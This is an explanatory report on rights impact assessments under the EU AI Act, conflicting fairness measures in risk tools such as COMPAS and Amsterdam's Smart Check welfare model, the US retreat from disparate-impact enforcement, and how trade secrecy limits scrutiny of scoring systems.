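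None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Many had thought about bias, and FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its similar 2020 study. But in four of the five fields, nobody mentioned the right most closely tied to that field.

| Field | Providers and deployers interviewed | Right that none of them mentioned |
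|---|---|---|
| Education | 5 | Education |
| Employment | 4 | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | 3 | Presumption of innocence and right of defence |
| Public benefits | 8 | Social security and social assistance |

In the fifth field, asylum, two providers saw no risk to the right to asylum. One of them was developing a system that detects dialects to help establish where an applicant comes from. An expert pointed out that if such a system fails to recognise a dialect, officials may presume that the applicant is lying.

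Organisations that did look for problems did not always act on the results. One deployer in employment had measured bias by sex and age, which raised awareness but led to no new measures or policies. In law enforcement, a system that estimates whether reports to the police are false had apparently gone without any assessment because its deployer believed it did not process personal data, although another expert thought it did.

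The organisations relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA warns that this can't be the only safeguard, partly because people tend to follow a system's suggestions. It was usually unclear why an organisation had chosen a particular measure or whether anyone had tested it.

The sample is small, and FRA does not claim that it is representative. "Nobody in law enforcement" refers to three people. The interviews took place before any template existed, and several interviewees asked for one. People who agree to discuss their systems with a human rights agency may well be more careful than those who refuse, so practice elsewhere could be worse. The study is good evidence that organisations overlook rights when nobody prompts them, but it can't show whether they will do better with a questionnaire.

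### When an assessment is only paperwork

Critics of self-assessment fear that deployers will complete the form because the law requires it and then do what they had already planned. The welfare office's project team will probably have chosen a supplier and promised savings before anyone starts the assessment. If a supplier sells the same tool to forty cities, it can write one assessment for all of them to copy. FRA expects some organisations to look for loopholes and do the minimum, and others to lack the knowledge to do better. It cites a Dutch pilot of a similar assessment in which some government bodies lacked the necessary expertise.

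A form can still help, because an office that has to list the affected groups may consider some of them, such as children, for the first time. One of FRA's experts said that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, nobody seems to have asked whether the system violated fundamental rights, and that anyone who had asked would probably have decided against it. But asking would have helped the parents only if someone had acted on the answer. Supporters of impact assessments propose three ways to make such action more likely.

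**Publication** lets outsiders see what the deployer overlooked. Public authorities must enter a summary of their FRIA in the EU's public database, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty. Private companies such as Ms Moreau's bank do not have to register one. A summary might leave out the "unknown" in the children's row. The welfare office could publish its whole assessment without revealing exactly how the tool ranks claims, and the table of harms and the planned measures would not help anyone cheat.

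**Participation** brings in people who know what the harm is like. A single parent could have told the office that frequent changes in working hours usually mean shift work. The AI Act does not require participation. Its Recital 96 says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Claimants may also hesitate to criticise an office that pays their rent. It would therefore be better to consult an organisation that represents them before signing the contract with the supplier, and to pay it for its time.

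The power to stop a project matters most, because without it the office can publish the objections and ignore them. Article 27 gives nobody this power. A market surveillance authority can order measures against a system that endangers fundamental rights, even one that otherwise complies with the Act, but it does not have to investigate when it receives a FRIA.

Assessments have sometimes changed or ended projects, though few well-documented cases exist and none of them was carried out under Article 27:

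- In 2019 Google had a consultancy, BSR, assess the human rights effects of a tool for recognising celebrities in videos. Google then offered it only to approved media and entertainment companies, limited the list of people it could recognise, and let celebrities opt out.
- In 2020 the ethics committee of West Midlands Police in England opposed further work, in its existing form, on a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence. The developers had found a coding error that made the model look far more accurate than it was.
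- In 2021 a DPIA found high risks in Google's software for schools. The Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using it by the new school year unless Google dealt with the risks, and Google agreed to changes.
- Amsterdam gave up a model for checking welfare applications after a pilot on real applications, not because of a written assessment alone.

These cases can't show how often assessments work, because projects that an assessment ends early usually leave no public trace, and neither do assessments that everyone ignores. But in the first three cases, people outside the project team examined the system or its results, and in the Dutch case the schools had a regulator's support and could credibly threaten to leave. A single welfare office has less influence over its supplier, but it can at least include a right to cancel in the contract and give the final decision to a manager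 who isn't responsible for the promised savings.

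## Equal treatment as a measurable requirement

The welfare office in the last example planned to stop its trial if the tool selected single parents with correct claims more than 1.5 times as often as other people with correct claims. It could hardly have set such a limit for the right to family life. Engineers and regulators turn non-discrimination into numbers more often than any other right, because it involves comparing groups, which anyone with the records can count. However, the office would have got a different ratio if it had compared all single parents with all other claimants, and the law doesn't say which ratio to use.

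### Direct and indirect discrimination

In European law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A bank that deducts points from a credit score because of the applicant's ethnic origin discriminates directly, whatever its motive. Accurate statistics seldom justify such treatment. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the CJEU struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums where reliable data showed different risks.

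Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies the rule can't justify it. Suppose Ms Moreau's bank deducts points for part-time work, which more women than men do. The bank must show that the deduction serves a legitimate aim, such as avoiding bad loans, and that no less harmful rule would achieve that aim about as well. If dropping the deduction would raise defaults from 2.0% to 2.1% of loans, the bank would struggle to show that the deduction is necessary. If defaults would double, its case would be much stronger. The same gap between groups can therefore be lawful at one bank and unlawful at another, depending on whether the operator can justify the rule that causes it.

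Deleting sex or ethnic origin from a model's inputs prevents only the most obvious direct discrimination. The model can still use facts that correlate with them, and some facts are so closely tied to a characteristic that courts treat the two as the same. The CJEU, for example, treats a refusal to hire someone because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination.

US lawyers call the two forms disparate treatment and disparate impact. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the traditional test for disparate impact in employment under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The claimant must first show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the claimant then wins only by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

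### Three ways to measure equality

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who are likely to have a new arrest within two years. It could treat two groups equally in at least three senses:

- **Equal selection rates:** the tool flags the same share of each group. The impact ratio in US hiring audits compares these rates.
- **Equal error rates:** among people who will have no new arrest, the tool wrongly flags the same share of each group (the false alarm rate). Among people who will have one, it overlooks the same share (the miss rate).
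- **Equal predictive value:** among the people it flags, the same share of each group goes on to have a new arrest.

A defendant who would never reoffend has most reason to care about the false alarm rate, because it is his chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge who reads the flags may care more about predictive value, because she wants a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant.

The measures also need different data. An auditor can calculate selection rates from the decisions alone, but for error rates she also has to know what would have happened if the people who were refused had been accepted. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell how many it refused wrongly unless it lends to some of them as a test. This is probably one reason hiring audits use selection rates.

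### Why the measures conflict

If the groups have different base rates, no tool can satisfy all three. In 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation that ties the measures together. It uses these symbols:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that will have a new arrest
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the miss rate
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct
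- FPR, the false positive rate, is the false alarm rate

In a group of *N* people, *pN* will have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will have no new arrest gives the false alarm rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

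If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only the first fraction can differ, and it differs whenever the base rates do. Here is an example with 3,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest (base rate) | 1,500 (50%) | 600 (20%) |
| Correct flags | 1,050 | 420 |
| False alarms | 700 | 280 |
| Selection rate | 58% | 23% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 60% |
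| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 47% | 12% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be arrested later, and the tool misses the same share of future arrests in each group. Yet among people who will not be arrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

The court has to give up at least one kind of equality, and requiring equal selection rates doesn't change that. If the tool flagged 40% of each group and 60% of the flags in each group were correct, it would correctly flag 24% of group B, but only 20% of that group will be arrested again.

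The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. Otherwise, even a tool that makes no mistakes can't satisfy every measure. Its error rates and predictive value would be the same for both groups, but it would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B. A more accurate tool can still narrow several gaps at once without closing them all.

### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to a public argument about COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. These figures come from its published counts and treat a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest:

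| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| False alarm rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants had received a medium or high score almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that such a score meant nearly the same for both groups, because 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one had a new arrest. Both sets of figures are correct. Even if COMPAS had the same predictive value and miss rate for both groups as it had for Black defendants, the equation would give a false alarm rate of 27% for white defendants, against 45% for Black defendants.

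A serious objection to judging a tool by its false alarm rates is that they depend on who else is in the group. If police started arresting many more low-risk white people for minor offences, the false alarm rate for white defendants would fall, even though the tool would treat everyone as it did before. Northpointe's preferred measure also has a problem, because it relies on arrest records. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, some of the "correct" predictions reflect policing and not behaviour. Nobody can detect this by computing another fairness measure from the same records.

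A judge could bring the false alarm rates together by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants. Two people with the same score would then get different treatment because of their race, which is what the law on direct discrimination is meant to prevent. (Whether defendants may learn how COMPAS calculates a score was a separate dispute, the Loomis case.)

### What the law settles and what it leaves open

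Discrimination law doesn't specify which fairness measure to use, but it rules out some ways of satisfying one. Since 1991, US federal law has banned employers from using different cut-offs on employment tests by race or sex, and EU law allows preferences based on these traits only within narrow limits. A bank faces less legal risk if it looks for a less harmful model before making any decisions, for instance by removing a deduction for part-time work for all applicants.

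The law largely leaves courts to decide how large a gap is unacceptable. In 1999 the CJEU considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In the figures before it, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, an impact ratio of 0.89. The Court indicated that the difference did not look considerable. When the case returned to Britain, most judges in the House of Lords held that the gap did count, partly because it had lasted for years, but they accepted the government's justification.

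The judges compared selection rates, which suited a length-of-service rule because it makes no predictions and so has no false alarms. With a predictive model, a rejected applicant might cite selection rates to show a disadvantage, and the bank might cite equal predictive value to justify it. Courts have decided few such cases. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts points out that one can really establish discrimination only after it has happened. A good test result before launch therefore reduces the legal risk but does not remove it.

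### The US retreat from disparate impact

The US federal government is abandoning disparate impact, the part of discrimination law for which these measurements matter most. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to eliminate it from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's Regulation B has stated that the federal law on credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact. The agency had already stopped looking for it and now seeks direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The departments of Transportation, Education, and Health and Human Services have made similar changes, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*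 (2026), ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

The main document on hiring is a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 on the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination. The department considers the guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability "without regard to an employer's likely intent" and so push employers to make decisions by race. Knappenberger reports that the department would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices.

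A screening model trained on the records of successful employees would almost always pass this test, because its scores correlate somewhat with success. The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that laws against intentional discrimination are inadequate here, since developers rarely design AI systems to discriminate. This seems right for most models that learn from past data. The department's worry has some basis, because an employer that fears being sued over a gap may hire by race to close it. But the traditional test already let employers justify a gap, so it didn't impose liability for statistics alone.

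The change affects enforcement more than the law itself. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that no agency can repeal what Congress has written into Title VII. Private and state claims also survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In lending, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the largest effects on credit cards, car finance and personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act still covers many mortgages. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. NFHA (2026),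 a fair housing group, reports that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing these protections.

The opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing their tools for unintended bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that doesn't test avoids creating evidence against itself, but a rejected applicant's expert may find a gap between groups first, along with a fairer alternative that the employer never looked for. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

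On balance, testing still looks like the safer choice, if it happens before the tool affects anyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern among those who passed. By contrast, choosing whichever of two models is fairer when tested on past data does not take a promotion away from anyone who has earned it.

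Employers may also lose the four-fifths rule, their usual measure of equal treatment in hiring. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the rule. New York City's bias audits would continue because a city law requires them.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, published a draft policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group, commented that bias itself causes inaccurate results. Correcting for bias can lower a model's accuracy as measured on past data, but if prejudiced recruiters produced those data, the lower figure may only mean that the model reproduces their prejudice less closely.

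### Why testing needs sensitive data

Comparing results for two groups requires knowing who belongs to each. Under the GDPR, a bank can usually use the sex and age data in its files for this comparison, subject to the ordinary rules. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of data, which organisations may process only under a specific exception. A bank that obeys this rule by collecting nothing about ethnic origin can't find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic minority.

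In July 2026 the European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act to deal with this. It replaces a narrower exception for providers of high-risk systems and lets them process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, as far as strictly necessary. They must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them, for example by replacing names with codes.
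3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the provider documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Two of these conditions make outside audits harder. The fourth probably prevents a provider from giving the data to an independent auditor, so the auditor would have to send her calculations to the provider and trust it to run them honestly. Under the fifth, the data may have been deleted by the time she wants to repeat the test. The provider should therefore keep totals for each group, such as the number of false alarms. These totals contain no personal data if the groups are large enough.

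The article also doesn't help the bank obtain the data. Applicants can refuse to state their ethnic origin, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. If 90% of the majority but only 40% of a minority respond, the bank could miss a problem that mainly affects people who distrust it.

Article 4a extends the same permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Union gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences. The article allows this wider group to test for bias but expressly does not require it. From December 2027, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but a city with a permit tool outside the high-risk class can choose not to test it.

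### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to build a system that would satisfy all three demands. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which new welfare applications needed investigation. Until then caseworkers had decided, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. The city hoped for fewer investigations, a higher share that found errors, and savings of €2.4 million a year. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes the project's history and republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

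The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model, so that staff could inspect its workings. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background.

The city was also unusually open to outside scrutiny. It gave journalists the code, the documentation and several versions of the model. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, returning only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

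The city carried out a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment to protect applicants' rights. Three employees were to handle each flagged application before a decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

Criticism from the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A bias test could not have resolved this objection, because a system can burden every group equally and still be unnecessary.

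### The choice of a fairness measure in Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the city's original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False alarm rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

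The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply base rates of about 47% and 60%, so some conflict between these results was unavoidable.

The city decided to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly over the groups. This is a reasonable aim, but it protects groups better than individuals. Suppose the city wrongly flags 10% of all applications in each of two groups, and 90% of the applications are in order in one group but only 50% in the other. The false alarm rate is then 11% in the first group and 20% in the second, so a careful applicant is more likely to be wrongly flagged if more people in her group make mistakes.

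Even the base rates were doubtful. The developers had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, in which the city's staff had judged for themselves what deserved investigation. If they had judged migrants more harshly, the model would have learned to do the same. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

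The city then tested the original model on about eleven months of past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations test their existing process like this before they replace it.

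To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the person had a non-Western nationality and for more if the nationality was Western, and the developers did the reverse for cases that had been in order. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the correction was not meant to protect, also grew.

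Lighthouse goes too far in describing this as a mathematical certainty, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another. A perfect model would have narrowed every gap in the table, including the flagging gap, which would have fallen from 18 percentage points to about 13. But reweighting added no new information about who had made mistakes, so it could do little more than redistribute the model's errors.

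### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

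Lighthouse suggests that too low a cut-off caused the excess investigations, since mistakes were much rarer among real applicants than in the training data. The city could have fixed that by raising the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The interpretable model's curves show how each fact affects a score, but not why the errors fall on a different group of applicants.

Chance may have contributed to the difference between men and women. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women (invented numbers with about the same ratio), *z* would be only 1.4, too low to rule out chance. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that equal results by nationality might hide discrimination against, say, migrant women. Such subgroups would have been even harder to check, because splitting 1,600 applications by just four characteristics with two values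 each leaves an average of 100 applications per subgroup.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted to keep testing for about another year. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

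The city was probably right to stop, even if some of the measured bias was due to chance, because the model was no more effective than caseworkers. The tests served their purpose before the city had used the model on tens of thousands of people. The public record is less satisfactory. In September 2025 the city's entry in the Algorithm Register marked Smart Check as out of use, but the city still stated there that the model treated groups more equally and chose cases better than staff did.

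Caseworkers now screen applications again, although the city's own analysis found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. It could test the caseworkers the same way it tested Smart Check, because the tests require only their decisions and a second review of a sample of the applications.

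## Trade secrets, cost and other limits on disclosure

Amsterdam let journalists examine almost everything about Smart Check except the applicants' records. Most organisations disclose far less, and the companies that sell scoring and hiring tools have serious reasons for this:

- A rival who learns how a model works can copy it without paying for the data and testing behind it.
- Applicants who know the rules may change what they report without becoming better borrowers or employees.
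- Fraudsters and hackers can use the same details to get past the system.
- Documentation, explanations and audits cost money, and small firms feel this most.
- A company that looks for faults in its own system and writes them down creates evidence against itself.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it protects customers as well as companies. If a bank published its fraud rules, fraudsters would use them to avoid detection, and honest borrowers would pay for the losses through higher interest. If every test report could end up in court, some companies would stop testing and leave faults in their systems.

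These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy, though. The risk that applicants will game a rule is a reason to withhold it from them, but not from a judge.

### Copying, gaming and security

Simple models are easy to copy even if their formula is secret. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues sent queries to models on two commercial services and reconstructed the models from the answers. They made an equivalent copy of a decision tree for German loan data with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes, and of a logistic regression that predicted people's income with 1,485 queries in two and a half minutes.

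A rival bank could hardly submit 1,150 loan applications unnoticed to copy a lender's model, so lenders are safer than these figures suggest. A copied model also goes out of date, and the rival lacks the repayment records to refit it. For many lenders, the data are probably worth more than the formula. The data behind COMPAS may also be worth more than its formula, since Rudin's three-rule model was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

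Whether applicants can game a model depends on the facts it uses. Adding the word "leadership" to a CV doesn't make a job applicant better at leading, but paying off card debt usually does make a borrower a better risk. In a field experiment in Kenya, the economist Daniel Björkegren and colleagues paid people according to how they used their phones, and some changed their phone use once they knew the rule. Rules designed to allow for such changes worked better than ordinary ones. FICO has long told consumers that payment history makes up 35% of its best-known credit score and amounts owed 30%, and lenders still rely on the score.

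The security argument is stronger, because an attacker with a model's weights can search for its failures as efficiently as an auditor can. This is a good reason not to publish a fraud detector's weights, but it doesn't justify a bank's refusal to tell an applicant which facts about her it used in its decision.

### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report for the sentencing judge included his COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

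Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated it as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check the accuracy of information that had helped send him to prison. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct those answers and argue that other evidence contradicted the scores. The trial judge had also stated that the sentence would have been the same without the scores.

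The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it can't be the determining factor in whether a person can safely live in the community under supervision. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry four warnings:

1. The developer has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
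2. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risks.
4. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The first warning gives a judge a reason to be cautious but no way to tell how far to trust the score. Checking the answers doesn't let a defendant check how the score was calculated from them. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board turned down after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form, but without knowing how the answers were weighted, he couldn't show how much the error had affected his score.

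The concern that people could game a disclosed system is a weak reason to keep COMPAS secret. The Wisconsin court noted that COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history, which a defendant can't change. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

### The Houston teachers

Less than ten months after the Wisconsin judgment, a federal court in Texas dealt with another secret score. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared their students' test-score growth with the state average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not reveal its algorithm even to the district, which admitted that it never checked the scores.

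In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. Their expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The software compared teachers with one another, so one wrong score could affect everyone else's, and a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores to confirm her own.

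The district also refused to correct individual mistakes promptly. It told teachers that changing one person's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which would be "very costly" and might alter all the other reports.

The court did not treat SAS's trade secrets as decisive. It compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers had been entitled to test the samples themselves, but the samples were gone. The court reasoned that if a public agency uses secret algorithms in a way that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

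| | Loomis | Houston teachers |
|---|---|---|
| What the person could check | The 21 answers about him | A list of her students, but not all the test results behind her score |
| Role of the score | One factor among several, according to the court | An official ground for ending a contract |
| Local checks on the tool | No validation study for Wisconsin | None by the district |
| Outcome | Judges may use the scores, with warnings | The due process claim could go to trial |

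The outcomes differ less than they seem to, because the Houston ruling only denied the district's request to end the case early. The court dismissed the teachers' other claims, including a claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district then settled, agreeing to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses, according to the teachers' union AFT.

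Houston's approach is better for public bodies because it lets a company keep its secret while stopping a government from punishing people based on something nobody can check. The Dutch SyRI judgment similarly ended the state's use of its system without requiring it to hand over the model. But constitutional due process doesn't bind private employers in the United States, so a teacher at a private school could not have brought the Houston claim.

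### What regulators must keep confidential

In the EU, trade secrecy does not generally prevent a regulator from examining a high-risk system. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mostly governs what the authorities do with the material. They must protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must store the data securely and delete them when they are no longer needed. *Recital 167* (European Commission) gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities.

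The protection doesn't cover the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Certain high-risk systems that police, immigration and asylum authorities develop themselves get extra secrecy. The technical file stays on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may read it.

Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours companies because they can claim secrecy with little evidence, while the regulator has to show that access is strictly necessary. He adds that the Act has no procedure for settling the dispute. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure environment.

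Gauci overstates the problem, since Article 78 gives a company no right to refuse and lists effective inspections and audits among the interests that authorities must protect. But he is right that there is no deadline. If a company spends five months arguing over which data are strictly necessary, a deployer that keeps logs for six months may be close to deleting them.

In July 2026, the European Union added a procedure that lets a company under investigation by the AI Office read the Office's file, which may contain other companies' secrets. The parties negotiate the terms of access, and the Office sets them if they can't agree. The Office may always use the information it needs to prove an infringement. The procedure helps the company defend itself, but an applicant still has to rely on the GDPR procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which an authority or court decides what she may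 see.

Current law therefore generally puts a regulator's need for information above trade secrecy, but puts trade secrecy above the curiosity of journalists and competitors.

### Between publishing everything and nothing

Courts and regulators can examine secret material without publishing it. In competition cases, for instance, a court can set up a confidentiality ring, which lets only named lawyers and experts read certain documents. Gauci notes that the CJEU has accepted such rings even where the relevant directive doesn't mention them. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, adds that an authority might give the applicant a summary or a redacted version.

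| Form of disclosure | What it can establish | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Closed hearing, in which a judge reads the material | Whether the claim to secrecy is justified | Technical errors that the judge can't recognise |
| Confidentiality ring | Whether the company's account survives criticism from the other side's experts | Facts that only the affected person knows |
| Secure inspection on the company's premises | Whatever the examiner can test there | Later versions, and anything the company leaves out |
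| Independent expert who publishes only conclusions | Whether the system meets a stated criterion | Whether the expert was right, since outsiders can't repeat the work |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model produced this score from this input | Whether the input was true and the model fair |

Expert inspection can reveal what a company's documents omit. In 2016 a US federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to give the defence the source code of its DNA analysis program under a protective order. The defence expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in ways that users might not know about. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound, leaving a dispute that a court could decide.

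Cryptographic proofs are the newest option. The bank first commits to one version of its scoring model by publishing a hash of it. After scoring Ms Moreau, the bank computes a zero-knowledge proof, a short file that lets anyone confirm that the committed model produced the 9% from her data, without seeing the weights. Such proofs take a lot of computing for large models. In 2024, the zkLLM system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. A small credit model would take much less time.

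The proof shows only that the bank followed its own formula, so it would still work if the model deducted points for ethnic origin. A proof of this kind could have ruled out arithmetic errors in the Houston scores if it had covered all the students' data, but it could not have shown that the formula measured good teaching.

### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act come from a 2021 study that the think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the European Commission. The estimates are for an average system that costs €170,000 to develop, at a company that has not yet taken any of the required measures.

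| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Quality of training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for deployers | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost, or 59 cents per job application if the system screens 50,000 of them. Documents and information make up 27% of the total, while oversight, accuracy and robustness make up 63%. Cost is therefore a stronger argument against requiring developers to build the system carefully than against requiring them to disclose how it works.

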